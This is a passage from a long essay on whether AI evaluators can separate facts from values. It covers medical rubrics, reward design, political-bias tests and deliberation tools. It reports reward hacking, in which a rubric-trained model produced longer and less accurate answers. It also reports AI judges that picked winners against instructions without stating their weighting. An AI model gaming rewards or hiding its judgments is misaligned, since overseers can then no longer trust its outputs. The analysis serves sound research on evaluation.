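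GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' markings and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The points did not cause this disagreement, because the physicians were only judging whether a reply met a criterion, which is the part of the work that the proposal treats as factual.

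Many criteria aren't purely factual. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort them, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning that they call for a judgment of what is good. The models individually put the share at 71%, 76% and 91%, so even the line between factual and normative criteria is unclear. But normative wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement among physicians. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, and on 13% of cases without these problems. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

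The points have also drawn criticism from *GAPS* (2025), which objects that people weighted each item without a transparent rationale. The criteria themselves seem sounder, judging by a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026) compared that benchmark's criteria with medical guidelines, which supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. But a guideline that recommends mentioning a risk of bleeding doesn't determine whether mentioning it is worth 4 points or 8.

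The formula also contains a value judgment, because it lets good points make up for bad ones. A reply that earns 20 points for thorough advice and loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose still scores 10. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But it counts every criterion equally, and the researchers acknowledge that this ignores how serious different errors are. People can add a veto for failures that no number of points should offset, but they have to decide which failures those are.

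### What the list leaves out

Choosing which criteria to put in a rubric is a value choice too, and its effects are clearest in training. Since 2025, developers have used rubric scores as rewards for questions with no answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions, using a judge that applied the criteria accurately. Three frontier models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they did not.

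The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% for avoiding something or being correct. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so their preferences don't prove which answers were better. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing.

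A list of everything desirable may also include more than a good professional would say. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 of the cases, and their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. They may have written briefly because it was an exercise. Still, a model that met all 30 would give a very different kind of answer from theirs.

The best reply to this objection is that people can fix a list once they find what it leaves out. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) adds a second requirement to the reward, so that a sentence counts in an answer's favour only if it is both correct and necessary. On HealthBench questions, the model trained on the original reward beat its untrained version in 22.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on the new reward did so in 74.1%. But the AI graders tested in the paper agreed with stronger models less closely about what was necessary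 than about what was correct. What is necessary depends on the reader, since a frightened patient may need reassurance that a doctor reading the same answer would skip.

### Who sets the weights?

In practice, AI models often do part of the weighing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers set the weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They also tried leaving the weighing to a judge, which was given the labelled list and asked for one overall score. This second method produced the best model. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and the final test, which may have inflated the result. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights are easier to interpret but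 can be brittle.

Other projects go further:

- *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the criteria in pairs and works out the weights from its choices. This predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did, but the paper warns that the model may lack the knowledge to do this in healthcare.
- *ABench* (2026), a test of models' values, lets a model choose both the criteria and the weights, with people spot-checking the results. The model usually gives the most weight to criteria about core values.
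- Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, keep a model's list of criteria only if a judge using it reaches the choice already recorded in their data. A list that exposed a fault the original raters had overlooked could therefore be thrown out.

Even weights that people set may change during training. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a method that shifts weight between criteria according to how the model's current attempts differ. That can be sensible, since the model learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt meets, but the published weights may not be the ones that shaped the model. Letting a model set the weights may not help much either. When *RUBAS* (2026) trained agents to behave safely, a single fixed set of weights did as well as, or slightly better than, weights that a judge wrote for each task.

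The public can also set the standard. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and it replaced the company's list with one from the public:

1. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
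2. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept the statements that had support across the groups.
3. The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles for training.
4. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, then compared them.

The two lists overlapped by about half, and the public's list emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

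This shows that the public can write usable principles, but it doesn't settle the hardest trade-offs. The list omitted statements that divided the groups, such as whether an AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A list of principles also doesn't specify which should take priority when two conflict. In the original form of Constitutional AI, the trainer picks a principle at random for each comparison, so a subject with five principles comes up five times as often as a subject with one. The number of principles on a subject therefore gives it a weight that nobody voted on. Participants could vote directly on conflicts between principles by comparing pairs of answers in which each answer satisfies a different principle.

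### When is the evidence good enough?

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and some argue that it brings values into the findings themselves. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An AI evaluator makes the same kind of decision when it marks a criterion as "met".

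Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the best-known reply, which is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. For an evaluator, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that an item is good, A the cost of passing a bad item and R the cost of failing a good one. Passing the item costs (1 − p) × A on average, and failing it costs p × R. Passing is therefore better when:

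p > A / (A + R)

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a recommended dose is safe at 90%. If passing a dangerous dose is 50 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold for passing is 50/51, or about 98%, and the reply fails. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the reply passes. The evaluator gives the same 90% in both cases, and people decide how bad each mistake is.

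Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 90%, he argued, is to accept the claim that the probability is 90%, so the scientist must still decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that scientists face this choice earlier, when they classify the raw evidence. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours.

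These points are right, but they matter less where people can check the probabilities. If about 90 of every 100 doses that an evaluator rates 90% likely to be safe turn out to be safe, its users can set their own threshold without knowing how it handled borderline evidence. They can't check a verdict like "the reply is suitably cautious" this way, because nothing that happens later shows whether it was. The threshold can also shift without anyone choosing to change it, as seems to have happened when Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges a bare prompt instead of a detailed one.

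### Words that describe and judge at once

Some criteria use words that combine facts and values. Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, calls such concepts "thick". Calling a reply "cruel", for example, both describes and condemns it. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, argues that we can't separate the two. Someone who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher without needing to add that the teacher is a bad one.

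A team could replace the word "cruel" with plainer questions, such as whether a reply mocked the user and whether the user had mentioned a bereavement. This helps, but a list of plain facts tends to cover either too much or too little. For example, a test for mockery would flag kind teasing between friends and miss a cruel sentence that was politely worded. Adding "without good reason" to fix the list brings back the value judgment.

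A better response is to ask the AI to predict how a particular group of people would apply the word. A survey could show whether most of 100 hospice nurses would call a reply cruel, so that is a factual question. AI evaluators may be good at predicting this. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and an AI judge used the same fixed rubric to score how far AI agents had acted on particular values. The judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the psychologists' average, and its most common mistake was to give full credit for something half done.

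Somebody still has to choose the group, and the choice can change the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used data in which four people had compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also picked an overall winner. It applied a rule that avoids weighing the criteria against each other, under which an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that person's own findings, and in 28.8% when applied to the average findings of the other three people.

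The weights can't explain that gap, because the rule doesn't use any. People disagreed about how helpful, truthful and harmless the answers were. The 0.6% may be too low, because someone who already prefers an answer may rate it higher on everything. Even so, a person who sets the weights but takes the findings from someone else, or from an AI, may get verdicts they would reject.

### How to find a hidden value judgment

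Pan and colleagues also provide a test for whether a judge has done some weighing of its own:

1. People state the range of weights they would accept.
2. A program works out the gap between the two answers' scores across that range.
3. If the same answer wins throughout, the rubric settles the matter.
4. If the winner changes, or the answers can tie, the rubric doesn't settle it. Someone must add a rule and record it, or a person must decide.

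In the heartburn example, A's lead over B is 3 points minus the points for warning signs. If the clinics agree only that warning signs deserve between 2 and 4 points, the lead runs from +1 to −1, so the winner depends on the exact number. If they agree on 4 to 6 points, B always wins and they needn't agree on the exact number.

When criteria conflict and nobody has specified how to weigh them, a judge that picks a winner has chosen the weights itself. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact findings for pairs of answers and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. When a model's choice stayed the same after the answers swapped places, it always favoured the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions banned deciding by majority.

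Models that reason step by step before answering did much better, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. But good reasoning can't determine a trade-off that nobody has specified. When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials where the criteria conflicted. In 119 of those 176, it didn't say which criterion it had treated as more important. A team can reduce this problem by asking the model only for its findings and having a program combine them.

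Many verdicts need no weighing. In 78% of another set of 30,425 comparisons, which people had scored on four criteria, one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Pan and colleagues then let each criterion count for between 20% and 40% of the total, which settled another 2.5%. These added verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the first group. In a variant, safety could count for up to 55%, enough to outweigh the other three criteria together. The 238 cases in which safety favored one answer and all the other criteria favored the other were then left undecided, for a person to review.

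The weights are only one place where a value judgment can hide, and the others need different checks.

| Where it hides | How to detect it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The winner changes within the range of weights that people accept | Decide the case, or add a rule and publish it |
| The threshold for "met" | The balance of false acceptances and false rejections shifts when only the prompt changes | Ask for probabilities and set the threshold |
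| The wording of a criterion | Different groups mark the same answer differently | Ask a narrower question, or name the group whose view counts |
| The list of criteria | Judges with the list and readers without it prefer different answers | Ask the readers what is missing, and revise the list |

Separating facts from values works best for criteria such as "the reply tells the patient to stop taking the drug before surgery". An AI can check whether the reply says this, a pharmacist can check whether the advice is right, and the clinic can decide how many points to give it. For a criterion such as "the reply respects the patient's wishes", the AI's yes or no already depends on a view of what respect requires. People who set the weight afterwards can change how much that view counts, but not the view itself.

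## Should contested moral and political verdicts stay with people even if AI judges them well?

People can object to an AI's moral or political verdict because it is wrong, or because the AI has no right to decide. Suppose a social network removes a woman's post about immigration after an AI judge labels it hateful. She may argue that the post wasn't hateful. She may also ask who gave a company's software the power to settle what counts as hatred in a public debate, and that objection would stand even if most people agreed with the label.

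Better models address only the objection that AI judges make mistakes. If the error rate of a social network's AI judge falls from 20% to 1%, the network will remove far fewer posts by mistake, but its right to decide must still come from something other than accuracy, such as a vote or the consent of the people affected.

The problem is most serious for contested verdicts, on which informed people disagree because of their values. Political economist Andrew Hall gives the death penalty as an example in an article by Harrison (2025) for Stanford Graduate School of Business. People may agree about its basic facts but disagree about which values matter most.

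### Why knowing better may not be enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he denies that those people should therefore rule. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

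Estlund explained the reasoning in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). Even if economists do make better policy, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so we can't expect every citizen to accept economists' expertise as a justification for obeying them. The doubters don't have to be right, because in his view a justification for power over other people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

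People can reasonably doubt an AI judge of political fairness, because a company with its own interests built it and outsiders can't inspect most of its training. Someone who doubts a formal proof can run a proof checker, but there is no equivalent for the claim that a post is hateful.

*The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) extends Estlund's argument from experts to algorithms. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for public decision-making that relies on algorithms, whether in bureaucracies, legislatures or courts. He worries that people may be unable to follow how such systems reach their results, and so lose the chance to take part in the reasoning or object to it. He considers both resistance, which means limiting the use of such systems, and accommodation, which means helping people keep up with them, for instance by enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either would work without risking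 other things we value about public decisions.

Danaher wrote before current language models, which explain their verdicts in plain words. These explanations help less than they seem to, because they may not describe what produced the verdicts.

Another argument is that people with power over others owe them reasons and a chance to contest those reasons. If a university committee punishes a student for an offensive essay, the student can ask the members to explain, show them what they misread, and appeal to someone who can overrule them. An AI judge can also give reasons and may change its verdict when the student objects. But it has no position to lose if its reasons are bad, and it may have changed its verdict only because the student pushed back.

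These arguments apply to fewer human judgments than they seem to. The contractors who label posts for a social network have no public mandate either, and the people they judge may never learn their reasons. Replacing the contractors with an equally accurate AI judge therefore loses little legitimacy. The loss is much greater when the AI replaces someone who answers to the people affected, such as a juror or an elected official.

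### The case for following the better judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known results-based defence of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that we should normally accept an authority if following it helps us act on the reasons that already apply to us better than our own judgment would. For example, a patient who wants to recover should follow a doctor's instructions about the dose because doing so makes the right dose more likely.

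The same reasoning can apply to an AI judge. If a newspaper editor wants to cover an election fairly, and she would treat the parties more fairly by following an AI judge than by relying on her own judgment, then by her own reasons she should follow it. Raz later added the condition that deciding correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse fails that condition, and some people would say that a community's moral questions fail it too.

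Leaving verdicts to people also harms people when AI would judge better. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year for emergency housing, and officials decide whose need is greatest. If the officials get 15% of these decisions wrong and an AI judge would get 8% wrong, keeping the officials means 700 more wrong decisions a year. A family that spends the winter in a car because of one of those mistakes gains very little from a person having made it.

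In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argues against Estlund that "because I know best", when it is true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes another reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He accepts that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to power, but argues that ignorant and irrational people shouldn't have power over others either. If he is right, the families in the housing example can object to careless officials without having to show that an AI is entitled to replace those officials.

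Following the better judge also requires knowing which judge is better. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified because it makes up for people's own unreliability, but only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't raise very similar problems. The editor's case may not meet this condition, because if she can't tell whether an article is fair, she will probably struggle to tell which of several AI judges is.

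People may also have better options when they decide for themselves. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of rule by experts, but that the available choices may depend on who is choosing. For example, residents might follow a slightly worse noise rule they agreed on together but ignore a better one imposed on them.

Raz holds that an authority is justified if following it would make people act better, while Estlund holds that they must also be able to accept the reasons for following it. Raz's test seems sufficient when someone consults an AI for their own purposes, as the editor does. Estlund's has more force when the verdict binds other people, because they cannot check the claim that the AI judges well.

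### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Following an AI's moral advice in one's own life raises no question of legitimacy, since nobody is ruling anyone else. A person may still lose something, even when the advice is right. Suppose a man asks an AI whether to tell his dying mother an upsetting family secret. He follows its advice to tell her, and that is the right thing to do, but he has no idea why it is right.

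The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that such a person lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain why an act is right and to work out what would be right in a slightly different case. If the mother asks a follow-up question, the man won't know how much to say.

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) gives the opposing argument. If our mistake would hurt someone else and another person is more likely to get it right, refusing to defer exposes the victim to extra risk for the sake of our own moral independence. The argument seems right for a single high-stakes decision, and it would apply to an AI adviser that really was more reliable than we are.

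The loss of understanding is more serious when deference becomes a habit. A moderation team that accepts an AI's moral verdicts for a year may lose the ability to revise its own policy, or to notice when a new version of the model judges differently. If many organisations defer to the same model, fewer people remain whose disagreement could expose its mistakes. Team members can keep some of their understanding by writing down their own view before seeing the AI's, then reading its reasons.

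### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

AI companies already use AI judges to decide whether their chatbots treat politics fairly, and they do so under political pressure. In July 2025, the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI (Stray, Yang et al., 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test of political fairness that November, as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

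| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | About 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics from two opposing sides |
| What the judge looks for | Dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, refusing without good reason | Equally good help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
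| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Who wrote the standard | OpenAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that covers the same subject in calm and angry language. For example, one prompt is a neutral question about the role of the US border with Mexico in security and the economy, and another includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI wrote reference answers based on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used them to develop the AI judge's instructions and check its scores. The judge lists the faults in each answer and gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1.

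Among OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the highest bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own model answers didn't score 0. Angry questions produced more bias than calm ones, and angry liberal questions had the strongest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That total includes replies on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate among political replies could be higher. If 1% of replies concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

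Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to opposite requests, such as an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and another in favour of a Democratic one. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

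Sonnet 4.5 was judging itself and its competitors, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92% of the time, and Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. In a similar test, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions, and acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

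The AI judges' closer agreement shows that they apply Anthropic's rubric more consistently than people do. It doesn't show that the rubric is fair or that the judges are unbiased, since the judges may share the same leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges from across the range of leanings it had measured in AI models, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91). But they didn't place a deliberately balanced answer at the centre of the scale, and they strongly penalised right-leaning answers.

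The judges can also differ over what counts as equal help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Other standards rank the models differently. In 2026 Vetto, a commercial evaluator, tested newer models in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, using a panel of four AI judges. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, whereas an earlier Gemini had come first in Anthropic's test. When Hall and his co-authors asked Americans to rate answers for political slant, both Republicans and Democrats rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. The models differ because Harrison's article appeared before Grok 4's release, but the questions differ too. A model can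 write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone asks its opinion of the death penalty.

In both company tests, the AI applies a standard that people wrote, which is better than letting the AI invent one, but those people worked for the company being tested. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, but the company still decides how to use the feedback. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* proposes AI judges trained by a bipartisan panel of experts, independent of both AI companies and government. This would address the conflict of interest, but Estlund could still ask what makes the experts boss. Forum AI is also promoting its own service.

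### Letting both sides judge the answers

Stray and colleagues take the verdict away from the AI judge altogether. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on contested issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had each of them rate four AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Approval ran from 0 to 1. Their definition of a neutral answer has two parts:

1. No other answer wins more approval from one side without losing approval from the other.
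2. Among the answers that meet this condition, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

The table shows average approval across 20 issues for five kinds of answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
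| Grok 4.1, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's answers were as evenly received as the two-paragraph ones, but both sides liked the two-paragraph answers more. On these averages, the two-paragraph answer is the neutral one, and it was also the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues when the researchers analysed each separately.

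Presenting both sides is a position that some people reject. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a two-paragraph answer presenting both sides than for one that argued only their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers (public money for private schooling) because "there are not two sides". Having an AI judge reward balance is therefore a political decision, since it would mark down the answer that participant prefers.

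This method gives the people who disagree a direct say in the verdict, which no company test does. But researchers chose the issues, the two sides and the rule that each side counts equally. People can also approve of a wrong answer. An answer about slavery that pleased most voters on both sides in 1850 could have been badly wrong, and enslaved people would have had no vote. Stray and colleagues suggest that simulated respondents, checked against the real survey, could automate the test. That would be cheaper, but the verdict would again be an AI's prediction.

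### Can AI help people reach their own verdict?

An AI can also help a group find out what it agrees on without deciding for it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind that they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A group of about five people used it as follows:

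1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a program ran a simulated election on the predictions.
3. The group members ranked the drafts that did best, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
4. The system produced revised statements, and the members voted again.

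The researchers also had one member of each group act as mediator and write statements, with some training and a bonus for success. The groups preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the AI is better than a skilled mediator.

Discussion through the system also brought groups closer together. In one set of trials, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Minorities kept their influence. On average, they made up 29% of the members of a divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

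The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts, though their test would probably have missed a small effect.

In this design, the second model is an AI judge that predicts what each person will approve. Its mistakes do limited damage because the members then vote for themselves, but it influences which statements they get to vote on. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others say that such models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence. They also accept that language models' opacity can undermine the legitimacy of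 their output.

Some critics think the Habermas Machine misunderstands what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. An AI drafted the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants didn't set their own agenda. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the relationships between people that make democratic participation valuable. Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), and DeepMind said it had no intention of using his name again.

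Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a consensus. Describing disagreement is probably the system's best use on moral questions, since a clear account of where people differ helps whoever has to decide. But the system can't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written statement of those beliefs.

Evidence on whether people accept AI in this role is mixed. Tessler and colleagues' participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still endorsed them. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that uses AI may therefore lose the people most likely to object to AI. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative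 Outcomes'*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg add that participants may trust the system because they think it is more objective than it is. If so, their approval is weak evidence of legitimacy.

Later work delegates more of the deliberation to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, which limits how many can take part, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. This saves time, but people who take part only through a representative don't hear their opponents' reasons or have the chance to be persuaded by them.

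The social network in the immigration example could use AI without giving it the final say. People from across the political spectrum, including immigrants, would help write the rule on hatred. An AI judge would handle posts that clearly break or comply with the rule. For disputed posts, it would set out the strongest case on each side. A panel whose members the public can name and question would then decide, publish its reasons and hear appeals. If the panel kept disagreeing about the same kind of post, the network would need to ask the people who wrote the rule to clarify it, because more accurate judging can't settle what they left open.

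## Must any judgment stay with people in principle?

Some verdicts would stay with people however good AI evaluators became, but fewer than the usual defences of human judgment suggest. Suppose an evaluator made fewer mistakes than any person, had no hidden aims, and had democratic legitimacy because voters had approved it. Most of the reasons for keeping people involved would then disappear, but four might remain.

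| Ground | Does it survive its strongest objection? | What has to stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is a person's own response | Yes for consent, partly for feelings | Consenting, and choosing for oneself |
| Someone must be answerable | Yes, but nobody has to make each verdict | The decision to use the evaluator, and the power to stop it |
| People have a right to a human judge | Perhaps, for a few verdicts | Condemning and pardoning |
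| Someone must set the standard | Yes | Setting, revising and withdrawing the standard |

### When the verdict is a person's own response

Suppose an AI has read years of a patient's messages and estimates a 99% chance that she would agree to have her gallbladder removed. A surgeon who operates because of that estimate has not obtained her consent. The estimate is evidence of what she would say, but she gives permission only by saying yes, however accurate the estimate is. A prediction that someone would marry, vote or forgive also doesn't count as that person doing so.

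The strongest objection is that doctors already act without a patient's own answer when she is unconscious. They usually ask relatives instead. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed the research and found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' treatment choices correctly 68% of the time. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing to make such predictions. If the model proved more accurate than relatives, doctors would have good reason to consult it.

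But that would replace a relative's guess, and the patient's own answer would still override it when she woke. People can also delegate consent in advance, for instance by letting an AI agent accept any delivery charge under £10. The agent's acceptance counts because the person authorised it earlier, and she can withdraw that authorisation.

The case for keeping judgments with people is weaker for preferences and feelings. A music service may be better than a listener at predicting which song he will enjoy. A patient who felt humiliated by her doctor may tick "satisfied" on a form out of politeness, and an AI reading her messages might notice. But if she thinks it over and disagrees with the AI about how she felt, she is usually the best authority. Other people or an AI can judge whether the doctor behaved respectfully and whether the consent form listed the main risks.

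### When someone has to be answerable

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we blame a machine's maker or operator because they can know and control what it will do. When a machine learns from experience, nobody may be able to predict its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. He concluded that we must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Most AI evaluators don't keep learning after release, but their developers can't predict each verdict either.

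Himmelreich (2019) replies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist, but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that they can sometimes be welcome, because choices such as who gets the last ventilator weigh heavily on whoever makes them.

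The responsibility gap is smaller than Matthias suggests when people have tested the evaluator. Suppose a benefits agency finds that an evaluator wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims, and uses it on 20,000 valid claims a year. Nobody can say in advance which 200 or so people it will wrongly refuse. But the agency's director knew the error rate, so the public can ask her why she accepted it and whether those people had a quick way to appeal. A gap remains if the evaluator fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Liability law can decide who pays in that case, but there may be nobody who deserves blame, as when a careful official makes an honest mistake.

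This argument therefore still supports requiring, for any verdict that can seriously harm someone, a named person who understands the evaluator well enough to answer for it and has the power to stop it. It doesn't require a person to make each verdict, and adding one can hide who is responsible.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes what happened after police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple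 zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

An AI might one day be answerable for its own judgments, if it could understand blame and had something to lose. Nobody has shown that any current system meets those conditions.

### When the person judged may have a right to a human judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers shouldn't do certain jobs even if they could. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He thought that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, and that it was wrong to give computers roles that call for respect, understanding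 and love between people.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defends the opposite view, that we should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produces them. He proposes a test in which, for example, a program and ten average performers each carry out ten tasks, and ten experts assess the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. An AI judge would be assessed on whether its written opinions persuade the experts. If they find its sentences wiser and more compassionate than a human judge's, Volokh sees no reason to care that it feels no compassion. He adds that human judges often can't say with confidence why they reached a decision either.

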